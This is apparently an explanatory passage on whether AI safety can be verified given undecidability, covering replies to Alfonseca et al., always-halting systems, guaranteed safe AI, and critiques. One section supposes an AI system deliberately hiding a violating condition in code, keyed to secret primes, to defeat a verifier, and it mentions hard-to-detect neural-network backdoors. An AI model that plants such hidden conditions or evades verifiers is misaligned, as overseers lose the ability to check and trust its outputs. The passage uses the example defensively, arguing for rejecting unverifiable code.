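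They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that does not stop within T steps, and people who trust the system can prove this in a few lines. The system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. Whether a program stops within T steps is decidable, because one can run it for that long. But if T is 2⁸⁰, this would take about 38 million years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

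### Particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

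Alfonseca and colleagues themselves give an example that supports this reply. They mention about 40 five-state Turing machines that seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines with a proof checked in Coq.

However, particular programs can also be too hard for anyone to verify currently. The earlier function built on an open cubic equation has one line in its body, and in May 2026 nobody knew whether its assertion could fail. CSER writes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle, but this function shows how easy it is to write one that nobody can currently predict.

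Whether a particular program can be checked also depends on the question asked. No algorithm can decide for every input whether the single program HaltHarm will cause harm. But HaltHarm is not safe for all inputs, since some Turing machines stop. A company that requires a proof of safety for all inputs would therefore reject it without predicting individual runs.

### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI systems and propose building safe ones from the start. Designers would begin with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This gives an infinite collection of systems that all have the property.

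Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may not. A counter can force the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They argue that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable. For example, if a network's input is L bits long, one can check all 2ᴸ possible inputs.

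Loop-free integer functions always halt but still form an undecidable class, so halting alone does not guarantee decidability. The network can be checked in principle because its fixed-length input has finitely many possible values. Checking them all is usually impractical, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A judge function checks each output, and if an output fails, the system returns a fixed, acceptable answer instead. This works for any system that halts, even if nobody understands how it works inside. The extra test on u + p suggested earlier for the purchasing software is such a filter. For AI systems in general, they say the main difficulty is defining the judge function.

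### Rejecting what cannot be verified

Another approach is to make the AI system responsible for the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can require even an inscrutable AI system to provide safety proofs for the actions it recommends. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader research programme with three components:

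- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The system's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to find many of the proofs, and note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. Where safety cannot be proved, they also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

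The impossibility theorems don't rule out a verifier that is allowed to reject safe outputs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and points out that the system then cannot carry out safe actions whose proofs are too long. How much this matters depends on the work. It doesn't affect the purchasing rule, whose proof has two lines, but it would be a serious limitation for a company whose essential calculations involve products of variables and have no known proof.

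An AI system may write code that is hard to verify by accident, as with the cubic equation above. It could also do so on purpose. Suppose it chooses two primes of 1,000 digits each, calls their product N, and writes the purchasing rule like this, with a number B of its choice:

```
def permits(u, p):
    if u < 1 or p < 1:
        return False
    return u*p <= 1000 or (u*p == N and 1 < u < B)
```

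If B is larger than the smaller prime, the rule permits an enormous order that violates the requirement. Otherwise, the extra condition is never true and the rule is safe. Anyone other than the system would probably have to factor N to find out which case applies. Random tests would almost certainly miss the violation, and a solver would probably time out. The question is decidable because u and p cannot exceed N. An author can therefore defeat a verifier in practice without using undecidability. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem with neural networks, which can contain backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

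A company that rejects every "unknown" answer is protected in both cases. If the extra condition is harmless, an honest author can prove it by revealing the two primes. The company also loses nothing by rejecting this code, because the original rule does the same job. In the cubic example, the company may be rejecting a safe function that nobody can prove safe, which would make its system less useful without making it less safe.

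This assumes that rejection is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. They also warn that expensive safety measures give people an incentive to ignore them. If a verifier rejects too much useful code, a company may start making exceptions, which can make the system less safe.

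### The world model and the specification

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly raise problems other than undecidability. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, and that the real world rarely fits such a description. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough.

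Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system is actually safe. For n = 1,000, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and about 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

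Integer code avoids much of this difficulty. For the purchasing rule, the specification is a single inequality, and the world model is the programming language's definition of arithmetic. A proof about Python's integers still does not apply to Java's, because Java defines integer arithmetic differently and the world model is therefore wrong. Proving more theorems about arithmetic would not provide the world model needed for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a robust specification for such a chatbot would need a very detailed world model.

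### More capable verifiers

An AI verifier is a program, so if it is sound, it still fails to verify some safe functions, regardless of its size or training data. Panigrahy and Sharan's result also covers systems that make random choices.

A more capable verifier can still settle many more of the cases people care about. If it gives only a verdict, people have to trust it, and a wrong verdict of "safe" may let dangerous code through. If it instead writes a proof that a fixed checker can check, a company can accept more safe code as AI improves, without trusting the AI system's judgement.
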